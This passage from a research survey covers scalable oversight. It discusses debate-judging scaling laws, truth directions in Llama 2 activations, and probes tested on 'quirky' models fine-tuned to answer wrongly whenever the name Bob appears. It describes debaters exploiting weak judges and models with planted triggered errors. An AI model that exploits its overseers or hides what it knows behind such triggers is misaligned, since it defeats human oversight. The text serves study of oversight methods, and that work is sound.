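### What persuasion without an opponent can show

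Nobody argued against the persuaders in these experiments, so they were closer to consultants than to debaters. The results therefore give only a rough upper bound on the threat to debate, since an opponent would normally undo some of the persuasion. The bound isn't strict, because a model trained at length against one particular judge might find arguments that work better than any tried here.

The trend with size is also hard to apply to debate. If a tenfold increase in compute makes both debaters more persuasive by the same amount, the gains may cancel out. When Khan and colleagues made both sides more persuasive, judges became more accurate, though *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* found that stronger debaters improved judge accuracy only marginally. Models' growing lead over human persuaders would matter most in a debate between a model and a person, or where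 only one side has learned to exploit the judge.

### The gap between judge and debater

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied capability in debate itself by varying both the judge and the debaters. They measured each model's general ability by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models, and gave it separate Elo ratings for judging and debating. The gap between the judge's judging rating and the debater's debating rating gives the judge's chance of reaching the right verdict.

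To relate skill in the game to general ability g, they used a line with a flat stretch at each end:

- Below some level g₁, the model is too weak to play, and its rating stays at a minimum, E₁.
- Between g₁ and a higher level g₂, its rating is E₁ + α(g − g₁). The slope α shows how much general ability helps in this particular game.
- Above g₂, further ability makes no difference.

Engels and colleagues ran three-round debates on 20 questions from each of four datasets. On TruthfulQA, the judges' ratings rose with general ability, while the debaters' ratings stayed flat. Two other datasets gave similar results, and on the fourth both ratings were mostly flat. Engels and colleagues expected the debaters' ratings to stay flat because debaters oppose each other, so a better model strengthens the true side as well as the false one. Stronger models could therefore argue better without raising the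 debaters' ratings.

They estimate that when the debater is 400 points above the judge in general ability, oversight succeeds only 51.7% of the time, compared with 50% for a judge who guesses. On Chatbot Arena, a 400-point lead means that people prefer the stronger model's answer about 91% of the time.

The two findings are compatible. If debating skill doesn't change with general ability, the judge's chance of being right depends only on the judge's skill. The low success rate would then come from a judge too weak to follow the debate rather than from unusually persuasive liars.

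The 51.7% figure is also an extrapolation. The strongest and weakest models in the debates were only 274 points apart, and the projection assumes a chain with the best possible number of steps, in which each trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one.

All the judges were language models, and the hopeful part of the result depends on judges improving along with debaters, which people won't do. If the flat trend also held for human judges, their accuracy would stay roughly constant as debaters advanced. But Engels and colleagues only prompted their debaters to win, and the trend might not hold for debaters trained on a judge's verdicts.

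### Truth directions in larger models

For unsupervised elicitation, the corresponding measurement is how prominent truth is inside models of different sizes. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, compared Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They gave the models simple true and false statements about cities, numbers and Spanish words, and looked for the directions along which the activations varied most.

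One test mixed statements that one number is larger than another with statements that one is smaller. The smallest model grouped them by surface details, such as whether the word "eighty" appeared. The middle model separated true from false, but in opposite directions for the two kinds of statement, so a probe fitted to "larger than" statements would label "smaller than" statements backwards. The largest model had a single direction that separated true from false for both kinds.

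Marks and Tegmark suggest that smaller models may represent something cruder than truth, such as how closely two things are associated. Because Beijing and China are closely associated, a model relying on this feature would correctly label "Beijing is in China" as true, but would also label "Beijing is not in China" as true. Larger models seem to develop more general features, possibly including truth.

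Probes also generalized better to new topics in larger models. In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly, whether or not they were trained with labels.

Marks and Tegmark then tested whether the models used the directions that the probes had found. They shifted a model's activations along a direction while it read a statement about a Spanish word, and checked whether its verdict changed. A score of 0 means that the shift did nothing, and 1 means that the model treated a false statement like a genuinely true one, or the reverse. For the directions that CCS found without labels, the scores were:

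| Statements used to find the direction | Shift | 13 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | False to true | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Cities | True to false | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| Numbers | False to true | 0.08 | 0.57 |
| Numbers | True to false | 0.17 | 1.02 |

All four scores are higher for the larger model. This is the best sign so far that unsupervised search gets closer to truth as models grow, though it comes from two models of one family.

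This doesn't settle the sugar question, however. The statements were uncontroversial, so almost everyone would agree with the true ones, and Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they can't distinguish truth from what is commonly believed. They did rule out the likelihood of the text as an alternative explanation, because probes trained to recognise likely text did worse than chance on some of the true-or-false datasets. They had also built the datasets to vary little in anything but truth, which would have helped truth stand out.

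In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose how such a direction could form. True statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside other false ones. A model that can distinguish the two kinds of text can therefore predict the next statement better. Their one-layer toy model first memorised individual facts and only much later learned to separate true statements from false ones.

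This suggests that longer training could make truth more prominent. But it should also make competing features more prominent for the same reason, since statements that a particular group believes appear together too.

### Models trained to err for one character

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built a competitor of this kind on purpose. They fine-tuned models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when the name was Bob. For example, Bob accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high. They tested whether probes could recover the right answers to hard questions in Bob's prompts.

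Their measure compares a probe's AUROC with a floor, from a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and a ceiling, from one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts:

share of the gap recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The average floor was 0.53 and the average ceiling 0.87, so the shares correspond to the AUROC values in the last column:

| Method | Questions used to fit the probe | Share recovered | Approximate AUROC |
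|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled probe on contrast pairs | Alice's easy questions | 75% | 0.79 |
| CCS | Alice's easy questions | 54% | 0.71 |
| PCA on contrast pairs | Alice's easy questions | 54% | 0.71 |
| PCA on contrast pairs | All questions, Alice's and Bob's | 36% | 0.65 |
| CCS | All questions, Alice's and Bob's | 15% | 0.58 |

The last two rows are closest to how people would use an unsupervised method, because a user wouldn't know in advance which prompts make the model unreliable. CCS lost most of its success when Bob's questions were mixed in. The model still represented the truth, since a probe with correct labels for Bob's prompts recovered 98% of the gap. CCS probably did worse because the mixture contained two self-consistent patterns, what is true and what the named character would answer. The mixture also contained harder questions, which may explain part of the drop.

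Using only Alice's easy questions is a form of easy-to-hard generalisation. It worked well here, but it requires knowing some situations in which the model is reliable. The averages combine models of all sizes, so they show how much damage a character can do but not whether the damage grows with model size.

### Whether truth or its competitors grow faster

As Llama 2 grew from 7 to 70 billion parameters, its truth feature became more general and surface details mattered less. That should reduce errors like those with the planted words "Banana" and "Shed", where the feature competing with truth is a word in the text. But features for what the user believes, or what a persona would say, depend on a good model of people, which larger models are also likely to have. A stronger model could therefore have both a clearer truth feature and a more dangerous competing feature.

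For a method that returns the most salient feature, how the features rank matters more than how salient each one is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that truth explains 5% of the variation in a small model's activations and popular belief explains 10%. If these rise to 15% and 20% in a larger model, truth explains three times as much as before, but the method still returns popular belief. If they reach 25% and 22% in the next model, the method switches to truth. The error could therefore stay the same for several generations and then drop suddenly, or suddenly appear in a method that had worked.

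Post-training could also change which features are most salient. Rewarding a model for approval encourages it to track what people want to hear, which might make the listener's beliefs more salient. Wen and colleagues tried a probing method that had identified flawed programs almost perfectly in a model deliberately trained to write them. On their own RLHF-trained model, it did little better than guessing. They didn't compare the same probe before and after RLHF, so RLHF may not have caused the failure. The small model may not have represented the errors in its programs at all.

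None of these studies measures the salience of both truth and a realistic competing feature across a series of model sizes or through post-training, and none examines the activations of a current frontier model. Hackenburg and colleagues could test commercial models from 2026 because measuring persuasion requires only chat access. Probing requires a model's activations, which outside researchers can normally get only from open models. The largest model Marks and Tegmark used dates from 2023, and the largest Canavan and colleagues used, Llama 3.1 70B, dates from 2024.
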